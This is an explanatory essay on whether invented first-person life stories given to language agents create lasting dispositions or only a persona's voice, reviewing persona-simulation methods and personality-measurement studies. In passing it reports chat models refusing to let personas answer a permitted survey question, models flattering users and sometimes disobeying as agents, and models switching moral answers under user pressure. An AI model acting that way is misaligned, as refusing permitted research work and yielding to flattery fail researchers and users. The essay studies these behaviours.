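# Do invented autobiographies give language agents stable dispositions or only surface styles?

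## What separates a disposition from a style

Developers and researchers sometimes write a life history for a fictional person and give it to a language model as the model's own past. These invented autobiographies are usually in the first person, and the people who write them hope the model will act on the values such a life would have produced. The result may be a lasting change in what the model does, or only a change of voice that leaves its choices the same. The two are hard to tell apart in conversation because a fluent model will sound like the character either way.

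### Models, agents and where a life story can sit

Pre-training, one stage of building a language model, exposes it to an enormous body of text and produces a base model, which only continues whatever document it receives. Even that requires some understanding of character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which a former colleague asks David for a reference for a job that David secretly wants. A base model continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. The paper compares such a model to an author who has to work out the psychology of every character in a book. A persona is any character that a model speaks and acts as.

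In post-training, developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it answers well in dialogues between a user and a helpful "Assistant". Chat services use this default character unless someone assigns another. Fine-tuning is the general term for further training that changes the weights.

A language agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and a web browser among the tools that agents use to pursue a goal. An agent can pay an invoice or write to a regulator, so whether an assigned character affects its actions matters much more than it would for a chatbot that only talks.

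A model's context window holds everything it can refer to while it writes a response. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to "working memory" and distinguishes it from the text the model trained on. The system prompt is a block of instructions at the top of that window, normally from the developer, who often uses it to assign the model a role. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that a role there focuses the model's "behavior and tone", a phrase that doesn't separate disposition from style. Anthropic's *keep claude in character* recommends detailed information about personality and background so that the model will better "emulate and generalize" the character's traits, but a model could emulate a trait without generalizing it.

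A developer who wants an honest agent to look after a company's accounts might give it the invented autobiography of an auditor called Mara. In the story, Mara discovers that a client is recording sales to customers who don't exist. Her boss tells her to drop it, but she reports the fraud anyway and loses her job.

The developer can put that life in the prompt, in a database or in the training data. If the whole story is pasted into the prompt, the model can use it for as long as it stays in the context window. For a database, the developer cuts the story into episodes, each one a synthetic memory, and software copies the episodes that seem relevant into the window. The quarrel with the boss might be copied in when the agent meets a suspicious invoice, but not when it drafts a holiday rota. Both methods are forms of conditioning, which means changing what a model does by changing the text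 it works from. Fine-tuning on the story instead changes the model's weights, so the window need not mention Mara at all. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing agents, makes the same distinction between prompting and training, and notes that training has to start again for each new persona while a prompt uses up space in the window.

### The disposition as a conditional

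Philosophers usually start by analyzing dispositions as conditionals. On the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M were C to arise. A glass is fragile because it would break if you struck it, though it may stand on a shelf for a century and never break.

Two well-known counterexamples to this analysis have close parallels in language agents. In the first, the glass is wrapped in packing material and survives the blow, though many philosophers would still call it fragile. The packing masks the disposition. In the second, a man hates styrofoam so much that he tears apart a styrofoam dish whenever he hears someone strike it. The dish is not fragile, but it mimics fragility because it breaks when struck.

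A system prompt that forbids all contact with outsiders could mask any honesty that Mara's story had produced. It is harder for an experimenter to deal with a mimic, in which something else produces the same behavior. Developers already train the default assistant character to be honest, so an agent might report every fraud it found even if Mara's story had no effect.

The thing to measure is therefore a comparison. Write P(action | situation, autobiography) for the probability that the agent takes an action, given the situation and the life story; the vertical bar means "given". Then measure the same probability with a control text, say an equally long story about an auditor who never met a fraud, and subtract:

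P(report | situation, Mara's story) − P(report | situation, control story)

Suppose the agent reports 60 of 100 frauds with Mara's story and 40 with the control. The story has added 20 percentage points. If the figures were 96 and 95, the agent would be very honest, but the story would have added only one point. That test could hardly have shown an effect, though, because the agent reported nearly every fraud even with the control.

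A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across situations that differ in task, wording, payoff and time. In the formula, the difference should stay clearly above zero as the situation varies. John Doris, a philosopher sceptical of character, sets a similar standard for people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), he requires a full-blown trait to be consistent across many kinds of relevant situation and stable over repeated trials of a similar one. Consistency is a demanding requirement. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* points out, nobody would call a person honest if she told her friends the truth but regularly lied to her parents and teachers.

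Mara should act the same way regardless of the client's name, the order in which a form lists the options, or the phrasing of the request. But she should correct a transposed digit and respond more strongly to a forged contract. An agent that treated the two alike would have misunderstood her story.

A surface style changes an agent's tone, vocabulary or self-description but not its choices. An agent with only Mara's style would make dry remarks about auditors and recall the morning she cleared her desk, but would still approve the forged contract. *Story Imprinting* (2026), a study of models fine-tuned on short stories about human characters, gives a clearer example. If every character in the training stories began each utterance with "YEAH", a model might pick up the habit by superficial pattern-matching, without needing to infer anything about the characters' personalities.

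Many cases fall between a style and a general disposition. An agent might keep scrupulously accurate ledgers but be careless with the truth everywhere else, which is more than a style but much less than honesty. Doris accepts that people have "local" traits like this, tied to narrow situations. Researchers have not settled which description fits language models. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that some regard model traits as surface-level artifacts of training data and prompts, while others regard them as reflections of internalized patterns of behaviour.

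### What psychologists learned from arguing about people

In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel pointed out that traits inferred from questionnaires persistently correlated at only about .20 to .30 with behaviour measured in other ways. He called this figure the "personality coefficient". Funder (2009) recounts in *Persons, behaviors and situations* that it set off a long dispute over whether persons or situations do more to explain what people do. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May had already found in 1928 that children's honesty in one situation correlated at only around .20 with their honesty in another.

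A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Its square is the share of variance, the fraction of the spread in one measure that goes along with the spread in the other. A correlation of .30 gives a share of 9%, which sounds negligible. If half of a group behave honestly and half score high on an honesty questionnaire, the same correlation means that 65 in 100 high scorers behave honestly, against 35 in 100 low scorers. An effect size is any figure like these that measures how large a difference is, rather than whether there is one. Mara's 20 points, from 40 to 60, correspond to a correlation of .20 when the experimenter runs equal numbers of trials with each story.

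The case for situations drew on experiments such as one from 1969, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry on moral character, in which people heard a crash and a woman's scream from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% helped, compared with 7% of those who sat beside a stranger who did nothing. The philosophers Doris and Gilbert Harman argued from such studies that most people lack traits such as compassion, since a compassionate person's help would not depend on something so minor. Doris has kept to this view, writing that "you can't squeeze robust traits out of r≤.3" (quoted in Romero, 2025, *Character Trouble in Times of Metascientific Trouble*).

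The replies greatly strengthened the case for traits. Funder notes that the well-known situational effects are about the same size as the personality coefficient, and that a correlation in this range yields correct either/or predictions 65–70% of the time. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook treatment, explains that a person's average behaviour over many occasions is more predictable than any single act, because variations between occasions tend to cancel out. Romero, though sympathetic to Doris's scepticism, objects to calling .30 "medium". Such labels come from the statistician Jacob Cohen, who admitted that he based them on intuition. Whether an effect is large depends on the outcome it concerns. An intervention that reliably reduced suicides would have a large effect even if the correlation were only .10.

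Anyone testing an agent should score what it does across many varied situations and expect a disposition only to make some actions more likely. Requiring Mara to report every fraud would hold her to a standard that people don't meet.

Questionnaires deserve particular suspicion with language models, for a reason that Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, set out formally. They model an answer x on a rating scale as

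x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ the trait, b a bias toward one end of the scale whatever the question, and ε noise. The key k is +1 for an item like "I worry about things" and −1 for its opposite, "I keep my cool". Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 5. A respondent who gives 5 to the first item and 1 to the second looks anxious. One who gives 4 to both has shown no anxiety either way, only a liking for high numbers.

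Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 chat models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Response bias accounted for 9–16% of the variance between people and 81–90% of the variance between models. Five models gave the same number for every item. The bias was weaker but still present in the ten proprietary models, which were the most capable of the group. None of the models had a life story, so the study didn't directly test whether such stories work. But its results mean that a high honesty score from an agent playing Mara could come from a habit of agreeing.

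### Five tests

None of the tests requires a view on whether a model has an inner life. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats belief the same way. It found that highly capable models are coherent enough for descriptions of their beliefs to predict their behaviour well, at least in one-off decisions, but grants that a sceptic could accept this finding and still deny that the models believe anything. Early models were not necessarily coherent enough even for such predictions.

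The most basic test is whether the trait changes what the agent does. An agent reconciling a ledger might find two payments for one delivery, both approved by a manager. If Mara's story has supplied only a style, the agent will speak warmly of integrity when asked about its values but flag the second payment no more often than an agent with the control story. If the story has produced a disposition, the agent will flag it more often, even in a session where nobody has mentioned honesty.

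The trait should also carry over to new tasks and wordings. Mara's story is full of ledgers and regulators, and a model could be responding to those words alone. So the experimenter moves the agent to a shop, where it is selling a repaired second-hand phone and a customer asks whether the phone has ever been repaired. If the story gave the agent only a style, it should sound like an auditor but make the same sales pitch as before. If the story gave it a disposition, it should be more willing to admit the repair, though perhaps with a smaller gain than in the accounts office, since human traits also weaken as situations become less alike.

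The next test varies the payoffs, so that being honest loses the agent a bonus, then a contract, then its place on the project. On the style reading, the agent responds to these losses just as it would without the story, however nobly it describes its choices. On the disposition reading, honesty becomes rarer as the losses grow, but at each level short of the extremes it stays more common than under the control story. Some decline is expected, because people who hold a value still weigh it against other things. Defenders of character made this point against Harman and Doris, arguing that people who failed to help may have had compassion that another virtue, such as obedience or trust, outweighed. An agent that stays honest whatever the loss is therefore suspect as well. If it reports a two-cent rounding error to the regulator even though doing so loses a client's business, it is more likely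 to be following a crude rule about discrepancies than acting on anything Mara would recognise as honesty.

A disposition should also persist over time. An agent with one would report similar doubtful payments at roughly the same rate in its third exchange and its three-hundredth, after a week's worth of spreadsheets has accumulated in its context window. A style gives no reason to expect more reporting at either point than without the autobiography, and the voice may also fade. The experimenter has to score voice and choices separately, because an agent could go on sounding like Mara long after her story had stopped affecting what it approved.

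The last test is to challenge the agent's value or its biography. A colleague might argue that every firm books a little revenue early, or a user might tell the agent, correctly, that it is a language model and that Mara never existed. Under the style reading, a strong challenge makes the agent either drop the character or invent more detail to defend it, and in both cases the story makes it no more likely to report the next forged invoice. Under the disposition reading, the agent remains more honest after the argument than it would have been without the story. Because Mara's story is meant to instil honesty, an agent that had really become more honest would have to admit, if sincerely asked, that none of it happened, and then still report the invoice.

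## How invented life stories are written and given to a model

A developer could write Mara's story by hand in an afternoon. Researchers who want thousands of lives, or one life with decades of memories, have language models write them instead. Anthology and a later, related method that stages interviews produce simulated survey respondents, while MemoryForge produces characters for role-play. None of these methods was designed to make an agent honest, so their evaluations are only indirect evidence about dispositions.

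### Anthology: one question and a match

In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) had a base model continue the prompt "Tell me about yourself". They kept the wording plain because academic language would have produced more educated narrators. The model picked each word at random according to its own probabilities, so the same prompt produced a different life story each time. The researchers published about 10,000 of these stories, which they call backstories.

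One narrator, now in their sixties, remembers breakfasts of Kool-Aid mixed with powdered milk. On the day before payday, the narrator's mother would spend the child's allowance on red roses at 29 cents a stem. The child would rather have had bread, but kept quiet so as not to take the flowers away from her. A reader can infer something about the household's income and the narrator's considerate nature, though the passage mentions neither. Moon and colleagues hoped that a model would make the same kind of inference, so that a story would determine traits that no list of labels includes.

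A random pile of lives won't resemble the people who took a particular survey, so the researchers had to match the two. They put each life in front of some demographic questions and sampled the model's answers several times, which gave a probability for each age group, income band and so on. The fit between respondent i and narrator j is the product of the probabilities that the narrator has each of the respondent's k traits:

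w(i, j) = P(j has trait 1 of i) × P(j has trait 2 of i) × … × P(j has trait k of i)

If a narrator is identified as over 65 in 80% of samples and as a woman in 50%, the fit to a woman of 70 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. "Greedy" matching gives each respondent the best-fitting narrator, even if another respondent already has that narrator. The stricter alternative matches each narrator to at most one respondent, so some respondents get a narrator that fits less well.

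The researchers then added the respondent's demographic details to the matched story and placed the whole text before the survey questions. They used the base versions of Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x22B. They took six to eight questions from each of three Pew Research Center surveys, which covered food and medicine, politics, and AI and human enhancement.

The researchers compared the models' answers with people's by Wasserstein distance. This is the least shifting of answers between options, counting both how many move and how far, that would make the two distributions match, so identical distributions have a distance of zero. On the food and medicine survey, two random halves of the human sample were 0.057 apart. Llama's answers were 0.254 from people's when the prompt held only a short biography assembled from demographic details, 0.238 when it held the same details as questions and answers,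 and 0.227 with a greedily matched story. On the politics survey, the distances were 0.348, 0.371 and 0.313, in the same order. The stories brought Llama slightly closer to people but left most of the gap. With Mixtral, they did worse than the plain biography on two of the three surveys. The paper's headline improvements, 18% in distance and 27% in consistency, match the figures it gives for greedy over random matching, so they shouldn't be read as the benefit of having a story.

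Random matching comes close to the comparison between Mara's story and a control story, because it kept the respondent's details and changed only the life, to an arbitrary one. Llama's distance on the food and medicine survey rose to 0.270, which is worse than with no story. So the life does affect the answers, and an ill-fitting one can move them away from what the model would have answered with the labels alone.

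### Interviews and "deep binding"

Anthology's life stories average about 470 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) generated stories about five times as long by staging an interview with ten questions from an American oral history project. The interviewer first asks for the narrator's whole life story, then asks about a crossroads in it, friends, the neighbourhood and daily routine, and later about politics, race, vaccination and mental health. A base model answers one question at a time and is given all the earlier questions and answers with each new one, so each answer depends on those before it.

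Base models drift off topic or contradict themselves when they write at this length. Asked for a life story, one produced credits for a recording of hurdy-gurdy music. A narrator might also grow up in California and later claim to have always lived in another state. The researchers therefore used a chat model as a critic to answer narrow yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it contained computer code, an editor's note, somebody else's comments or a factual contradiction. If a reply failed, the base model generated another. The critic didn't check opinions, so it didn't reject narrators for being bitter or eccentric.

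This produced about 40,000 interviews. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) patterned its own personas on them for a study of cooperation. In one of the researchers' checks, using the critic reduced the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and people's by 41% for Democratic personas and 54% for Republican ones. Longer interviews also brought the model's answers closer to people's.

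Kang and colleagues call the binding between a model and a persona deep if the model answers as a member of the persona's group would, and shallow if it answers as outsiders imagine a member would. These answers are the same on many questions, so the researchers chose surveys in which Americans misjudge their political opponents. In one, Republicans said whether they would support using violence to block major Democratic laws, and whether most Democrats would support violence against Republican laws. Democrats answered the same questions with the parties reversed. People in both parties thought their opponents were much more willing to support such actions than they said they themselves were. A shallow Republican persona, built from what Democrats believe about Republicans, would itself endorse too much violence, which would shrink the gap between its own answer and its estimate of Democrats.

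The gap among human Democrats averaged 0.445 over six such questions. Mistral-Small, a base model with 24 billion weights, produced a gap of 0.158 with demographic questions and answers, 0.201 with an Anthology story and 0.379 with an interview. The interview helped less consistently for Republicans. The gap among human Republicans was 0.398, and Mistral-Small came about equally close with either kind of story (0.280 and 0.278), while another model, Qwen2.5-72B, did clearly better with the shorter Anthology stories.

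A second survey asked people how warmly they felt towards the other party and how warmly they thought the other party felt towards them. Both sides overestimated how much their opponents disliked them. For Republicans, the overestimate was 1.18 on the study's scale. Llama-3.1-70B got the direction wrong (−0.77) when given only demographic questions and answers, but produced overestimates of 0.72 with an Anthology story and 1.01 with an interview.

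One objection is that the stories can state political views directly. The sixth interview question asks narrators to describe their political views, and one replies that they are "more republican because I like my taxes". A model given that answer has less need to infer anything from the rest of the life story. The party label alone can't explain the gain, since the prompts without stories also included it, but a stated opinion gives the model far more information than a label.

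The Pew survey on AI and human enhancement provides better evidence, because none of the ten interview questions is about AI. Mistral-Small's distance from the human answers on that survey was 0.196 with demographic questions and answers, 0.132 with an Anthology story and 0.094 with an interview. Something in the interviews brought the model's answers closer to the human ones on a subject the interviews had not covered, perhaps only a clearer picture of the narrator's education and class.

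### A past the agent can search

An interview included in the prompt stays the same whether the agent is applying for a job or attending a family dinner. Tang and Guo (2026) object in *MemoryForge* that people remember different parts of their lives in different situations. Their system therefore stores the agent's life as a database of synthetic memories.

The best-known forerunner is *Generative Agents* (2023), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, in which characters lived in a small simulated town. Each character had a "memory stream", a plain-language record of what it had seen and done. Software chose which entries to show the model by how recent, important and relevant they were. The characters started from a short description and gathered memories as the simulation ran. Tang and Guo instead begin with who the person is now and write a past that would have led there.

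The input is a brief description, π, such as "a 35-year-old scientist in New York". The output is a memory base M, and the system builds it according to

p(M | π) = p_ctx(c | π) · p_org(𝒫 | c, π) · ∏ᵢ p_sim(ℓᵢ, Gᵢ, Eᵢ | 𝒫≤ᵢ, c, π, sᵢ)

The formula splits a very hard request, "write this person's whole memory", into smaller ones, each using the results of the earlier ones. In the first factor, a model works out a context c from the description. The context includes where and when the person grew up, what the world around them was like each year, and a cast of relatives and family friends.

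The next factor divides the life into periods, 𝒫. The model picks milestones that the final identity requires, such as a doctorate for the scientist, and then plans backwards from the present so that the life leads to that identity.

The product sign ∏ᵢ means that the last factor repeats for every period i. For each period, the model writes a first-person summary ℓᵢ, a set of recurring events Gᵢ and a set of specific episodes Eᵢ. It bases these on the plan up to that period, the context, the original description and sᵢ, which contains the memories written so far and the person's state when the period begins.

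The specific episodes take the most work. One model role, the Screenwriter, plans a scene, another, the Modulator, decides what happens next and when to stop, and a Protagonist responds with speech, actions and private thoughts. To save computation, the system concentrates these detailed scenes in the last five years of the life and keeps earlier turning points mainly as summaries. If Mara had exposed her client's fraud ten years ago, the event most likely to have shaped her values would probably be reduced to a line or two about a difficult period at work.

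The scientist became Elena R., born in 1991, with eight period summaries, 18 recurring events and three specific episodes. She remembers her doctorate as a gruelling marathon. At monthly networking mixers she balances a drink while looking for collaborators. In one episode a journal accepts her paper after twenty months of work, and she has to start the paperwork straight away. Memories like these should help an agent talk like a scientist. But in the samples that Tang and Guo print, Elena never has to give up one thing she values for another, so it's hard to say what her memories would lead her to do if a colleague faked data.

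### Style, action and a score near its ceiling

Tang and Guo tested the system on PersonaGym, a benchmark with 200 personas and 50 questions for each, ten on each of five tasks. Two language models grade the replies from 1 to 5. The agents ran on small chat models, GPT-5.4-Mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-Preview. The comparison called "Anthology" in these results isn't the original method. Tang and Guo had a language model expand each persona card into a first-person story, and a chat model rather than a base model then answered the questions. These are the scores with GPT-5.4-Mini:

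| Task | Persona card only | Anthology-style story | MemoryForge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic habits | 2.27 | 3.03 | 4.26 |
| Persona consistency | 4.32 | 4.27 | 4.55 |
| Expected action | 4.64 | 4.79 | 4.90 |
| Action justification | 4.51 | 4.74 | 4.81 |
| Toxicity control | 4.97 | 4.92 | 4.52 |
| Average | 4.14 | 4.35 | 4.61 |

Nearly all of MemoryForge's lead over the Anthology-style story comes from the linguistic habits score, which measures whether the agent talks as the persona would. Without that score, MemoryForge averages 4.69 and the story 4.68, so the memories appear to have changed little besides the agent's voice.

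However, the action score had little room to rise. An agent that already scores 4.79 can gain at most 0.21, and MemoryForge gained about half of that. On linguistic habits, it gained a little under two-thirds of the available points. Measured from the bare persona card, it closed 73% of the gap to the maximum score on both tasks, so by this measure action improved about as much as speech.

I don't think the ceiling makes the action score more convincing, because of what the questions ask. In one, a divorced truck driver from Texas is on a river when his kayak starts taking on water, and the agent has to say what he would do. Under all six methods that Tang and Guo compared, the agents give much the same answer, which is to head for the bank, bail out the water and put safety before gear. Any sensible person would do this, whatever life they had led. Tang and Guo prefer the MemoryForge answer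 because it sounds like a man talking, while the others use lists. If the graders share that taste, part of the gain in "action" is also a gain in style. This is one question out of 2,000 on that task, but an agent with only a persona card scored 4.64, which suggests that many of the other questions are just as undemanding. The agent also only describes what it would do, and is never put in a position to act.

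The one score that fell may be more revealing. It was toxicity control, which measures whether the agent keeps its composure under provocation. When somebody at a music festival mocks the truck driver's favourite artist, the agent with only a card replies that different people like different things. The MemoryForge agent looks the critic in the eye and tells him to keep walking if he has nothing decent to say. Tang and Guo see a trade-off between seeming human and being cautious. The score also fell with the Gemini model, from 4.45 to 4.02, so the drop isn't specific to GPT-5.4-Mini. The memories may have made the agent readier for a confrontation, which would be a change in how it treats people, though not one most developers would want. But both versions of the truck driver go back to enjoying the show, so the graders may simply have marked down blunter words.

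Tang and Guo also removed each kind of memory in turn. Removing the specific episodes did the most damage to expected action, linguistic habits and action justification, while the period summaries mattered especially for persona consistency. A developer who wanted an invented life to influence an agent's choices would therefore do well to keep the episodes. But extra detail doesn't always help. On a second benchmark, SimulatorArena, where agents imitate real users of a chatbot, agents given the Anthology-style story reproduced 75% of the specified features of a user's writing style, compared with 88% for the original card and 91% for MemoryForge. Tang and Guo suspect that the invented details clashed with cards that were already detailed.

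### Do base models take on a life more readily?

The Anthology researchers would say that MemoryForge gives its memories to the wrong kind of model. Moon and colleagues call chat models "completely unsuitable" for writing backstories and say that those given a backstory take only positive and helpful actions. Minwoo Kang, who worked on both Anthology and the interviews, makes the fullest case in a doctoral dissertation, *User Simulation via Language Models* (2026). Kang argues that a base model treats a life story as the opening of a document and continues in the narrator's voice, but a chat model's training in politeness and safety tends to override the story.

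The theory behind this treats human writing as a mixture of speakers:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here u is what the speaker says next, c is the text so far and z is the speaker's state, including their background, beliefs and aims. The integral averages over every speaker who might have produced c, weighted by how likely each is. A life story in c rules out most of them. A base model learns to approximate this mixture because its training text has so many authors, though Kang doesn't claim that it literally computes the integral. Assistant training moves the model towards one helpful, careful kind of speaker, so a life story has a much smaller range of speakers to select from.

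Kang compared base and chat models from seven families on five collections of conversations, including Reddit threads, chatbot logs and dialogues about practical tasks. Each model had to write the human's next turn. The base models predicted people's actual words better, more closely matched how people ask, answer and change course, and used more varied language. This is good evidence that base models are better at writing like people in general, but weaker evidence about life stories, because the test didn't require the models to act on a biography.

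Kang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a chat model, refused to let its persona answer a survey question about closing voting stations in Democratic areas. Another chat model chose "Never" and explained that it should stand by what was fair, whatever the participant had said earlier. When chat models wrote the lives themselves, they kept producing young professionals in or near the technology industry, such as Alex Rivera, whose parents are both Seattle teachers and who discovers programming at a summer camp.

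Besides collecting these anecdotes, the researchers ran a quantitative comparison. They used a procedure that Park and colleagues developed in 2024, in which GPT-4o wrote expert notes on each interview and then predicted the persona's answers. On the questions about violence and other breaches of democratic rules, its Democratic personas showed an average gap of 0.460, very close to the human 0.445, but their answers varied far too little. The gap divided by the spread of the answers is 1.89 for people and 3.60 for GPT-4o. That fits Kang's theory, but the procedure changed along with the model, so the result can't show that assistant training caused the low variation.

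If Kang is right, both kinds of model have a drawback for a developer who wants an honest auditor. A base model would take on Mara's life most fully but would make a poor accounts clerk. A chat model can do the accounts, but its own tendency to be fair may override her story. This would be harder to spot with Mara than with a partisan persona, because fair answers are in character for her. Kang proposes a compromise in which a base model writes several candidate replies and a chat model picks one without rewriting it. The method is meant for simulating users in conversation, and whether it would suit an agent that has to act is an open question.

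### Why matching a survey is not acting on a value

Wasserstein distance compares the distribution of answers across whole groups. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say they would report a fraud at work. A hundred personas match them perfectly if any 60 say yes. If a different 60 said yes the next day, the distance would still be zero, even though many personas had changed their answers. Kang accepts that simulated survey respondents are judged by how the whole population answers. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) warns that researchers can reach false conclusions if they treat a model's answers as draws from a stable, real-world distribution, as they might with people.

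Anthology's consistency score is stricter. It checks whether a population's answers to different questions are related in the way real people's are. But it still compares groups, and the model could see its previous answers as it gave each new one, which makes consistency much easier to achieve than it would be from one day to the next.

Deep binding comes closer to a disposition because it requires the model to maintain a point of view even where that view is mistaken. A persona does well if it misjudges its opponents as badly as real partisans do. But this is still a belief about other people, and the persona might not act on it. Mara, for example, might come to share auditors' suspicion of managers and still approve the invoice when her own job was at risk.

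The answers in these surveys are statements, and what people say about themselves only modestly predicts what they do. Moon and colleagues leave the difference between stated intentions and actual behaviour to future work. Kang and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions and warn that a persona may not hold across tasks or over a long interaction. An experimenter could test whether a life story produces a value by choosing a narrator who says she would never support closing her opponents' voting stations. The experimenter would give an agent her life story, a budget to cut and a list of stations, some of them in her opponents' towns, then count which ones it closed over many runs and repeat the test with somebody else's life story.

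## Whether traits a model reports show up in what it does

Before researchers generated thousands of life stories for language models, they gave a model a personality in a sentence or two and tested the result with a questionnaire. Most used the Big Five, a standard model of human personality that covers openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The experimenter tells the model that it is, say, agreeable, and asks it to rate statements about itself, typically from 1 to 5. In early studies from 2023, Greg Serapio-García and colleagues and, separately, Hang Jiang and colleagues found that the scores changed as instructed. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) reviews this work and adds that larger models trained to follow instructions tend to show more pronounced and consistent traits.

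### What a questionnaire can test

If the prompt describes the agent as disciplined and organized, the model can agree with the questionnaire statement "I am someone who likes to tidy up" simply because it follows from the description. Similarly, someone who has read a novel could fill in the questionnaire for its heroine without taking on her habits.

Some evaluations come close to testing only whether an agent can repeat the description it was given. In *PsyAgent* (Meng and Chen, 2026), the prompt gives the agent a target score from 0 to 100 on each of the Big Five traits, along with a background that includes brief invented life episodes. The agent then answers a 120-item questionnaire, and its main score is 100 minus the average distance between its trait scores and the targets. The method gained 11.69 points with a one-billion-parameter model and 0.93 with a three-billion-parameter model.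 The main score mostly measures how well an agent can turn five numbers into answers that reproduce them. Meng and Chen call such scores proxies specific to their procedure, and for that reason they added outside benchmarks and a small human study.

In *Interpolative Decoding*, Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025) used a harder test. Psychologists divide conscientiousness into six facets, such as order, dutifulness and deliberation. Yeh and colleagues showed the model sample answers on three facets and tested it on the other three, then did the same for the other traits. Intended and measured levels correlated at between 0.69 and 0.83, so the model wasn't just repeating its examples. It may still have been using general knowledge about people, such as the fact that orderly people tend to be careful.

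Models also describe themselves in flattering terms when nobody has assigned them a character. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposites and compared the profiles with the public's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. The closest matches for the proprietary models included Data, the android in *Star Trek*. The models rated themselves as precise, kind and obedient, yet such models invent facts, flatter users and sometimes disobey when they work as agents. That comparison is loose, because a kind person can also get facts wrong. Prama and colleagues draw from it the narrower conclusion that the self-ratings come from the same training that shapes the behaviour and shouldn't count as neutral measurements of it.

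### *The Personality Illusion*

*The Personality Illusion* is the best-known test of whether models' self-descriptions predict their actions. It covered 12 chat models, six with 8 billion weights or fewer and six much larger, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B. All of them are now well behind the leading models. Each model answered a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. The models then did four tasks adapted from experiments on people.

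In the risk-taking task, the model chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, knowing that some were worth points and others carried a penalty that ended the game. In the social bias task, it sorted words such as "peace" and "violence" under group names such as "Black" and "White". In the honesty task, it gave one-word answers to factual questions, half of them altered to include made-up entities. It rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10, then rated it again when shown the answer a second time. One honesty measure was whether its confidence matched its accuracy, and the other was whether the two ratings agreed. In the sycophancy task, the model answered yes or no to a moral dilemma, then answered the same dilemma again with a user arguing for the opposite answer. The score was how often it switched.

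The researchers tested for links between each trait the models reported and each measure of their behavior. Only about 24% of the links were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce one as strong. Of those, 52% ran in the direction found in studies of people, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Larger models did better. Counting every link, significant or not, the smaller Llama and Qwen models matched the human direction 43–50% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, GPT-4o 68% and Qwen3-235B 82%. Only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance. Human research predicts a direction for 28 of the 30 combinations of trait and measure, so 82% is about 23 out of 28. That would be a rare result even among 12 models if the links were independent, but they aren't, because a model's trait scores tend to rise and fall together. The percentage also ignores the size of each effect,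 so a model could score 82% with links too weak to be useful.

The experiments above used no assigned character, but in a further one the researchers added lines to the prompt such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." They then tested how well a model's scores predicted whether this persona had been in the prompt. For self-reported agreeableness, the regression coefficient was 3.95, meaning that an increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount of spread) in the score multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52. For sycophancy, or how often the model gave in to the user, the coefficient was 0.03 (p = 0.67), which multiplies the odds by 1.03, so this score was almost no help in predicting whether the model had been told to be agreeable.

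The sycophancy figure varied somewhat with phrasing, from −0.05 to 0.32 across three prompt styles, and the highest value was statistically significant. A persona for self-regulation had no reliable effect on the card game in any style.

The prompts for that second persona used words like "disciplined", "organized" and "focused", which are close to a dictionary definition of conscientiousness. The persona showed up more strongly in conscientiousness scores (4.2 to 4.8) than in scores for self-regulation itself (2.2 to 2.9). The models seem to have followed the vocabulary of the prompt, as a person would when filling in a form for somebody else.

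### Were the tasks fair?

The design behind the 24% and 52% figures has a weakness. Without personas, a model's trait scores varied only because the researchers changed the system prompt, the randomness setting and the run. A consistently agreeable model would give nearly the same score every time, leaving little variation to correlate with its behavior. The persona experiment avoids this problem by deliberately changing the character.

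But the persona experiment used just two of the tasks, and it's debatable what an agreeable or disciplined character should do in either. The card game's instructions are to maximize points. If one of the 32 cards loses the player 250 points and the rest earn 10 each, the expected total is highest at six or seven cards, whatever the player's temperament. A disciplined player would presumably work that out, but if the default assistant already does, a persona that makes it more disciplined wouldn't change how it plays.

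The sycophancy task has a similar difficulty, because a compassionate persona's wording gives it reasons both to please the user and to stand by whoever would get hurt. If it has chosen the kinder side of a dilemma, it has a good reason to keep that answer when a user disagrees. For honesty, the researchers measured whether confidence matched accuracy, which is a real part of intellectual honesty but a small part of Mara's story. She could be very bad at judging her own certainty and still refuse to sign false accounts.

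Self-reported traits also predict behavior only weakly in humans, as Mischel's personality coefficient showed. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether the questionnaire was the problem. Their paper, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, is a follow-up that shares most of its authors with the earlier study.

### Asking about the act itself

Kocielnik and colleagues replaced Big Five questionnaire items with ones based on the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an action from a person's attitudes and intentions towards it. A Big Five item might be "I see myself as someone who is cautious". The new items were more like "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

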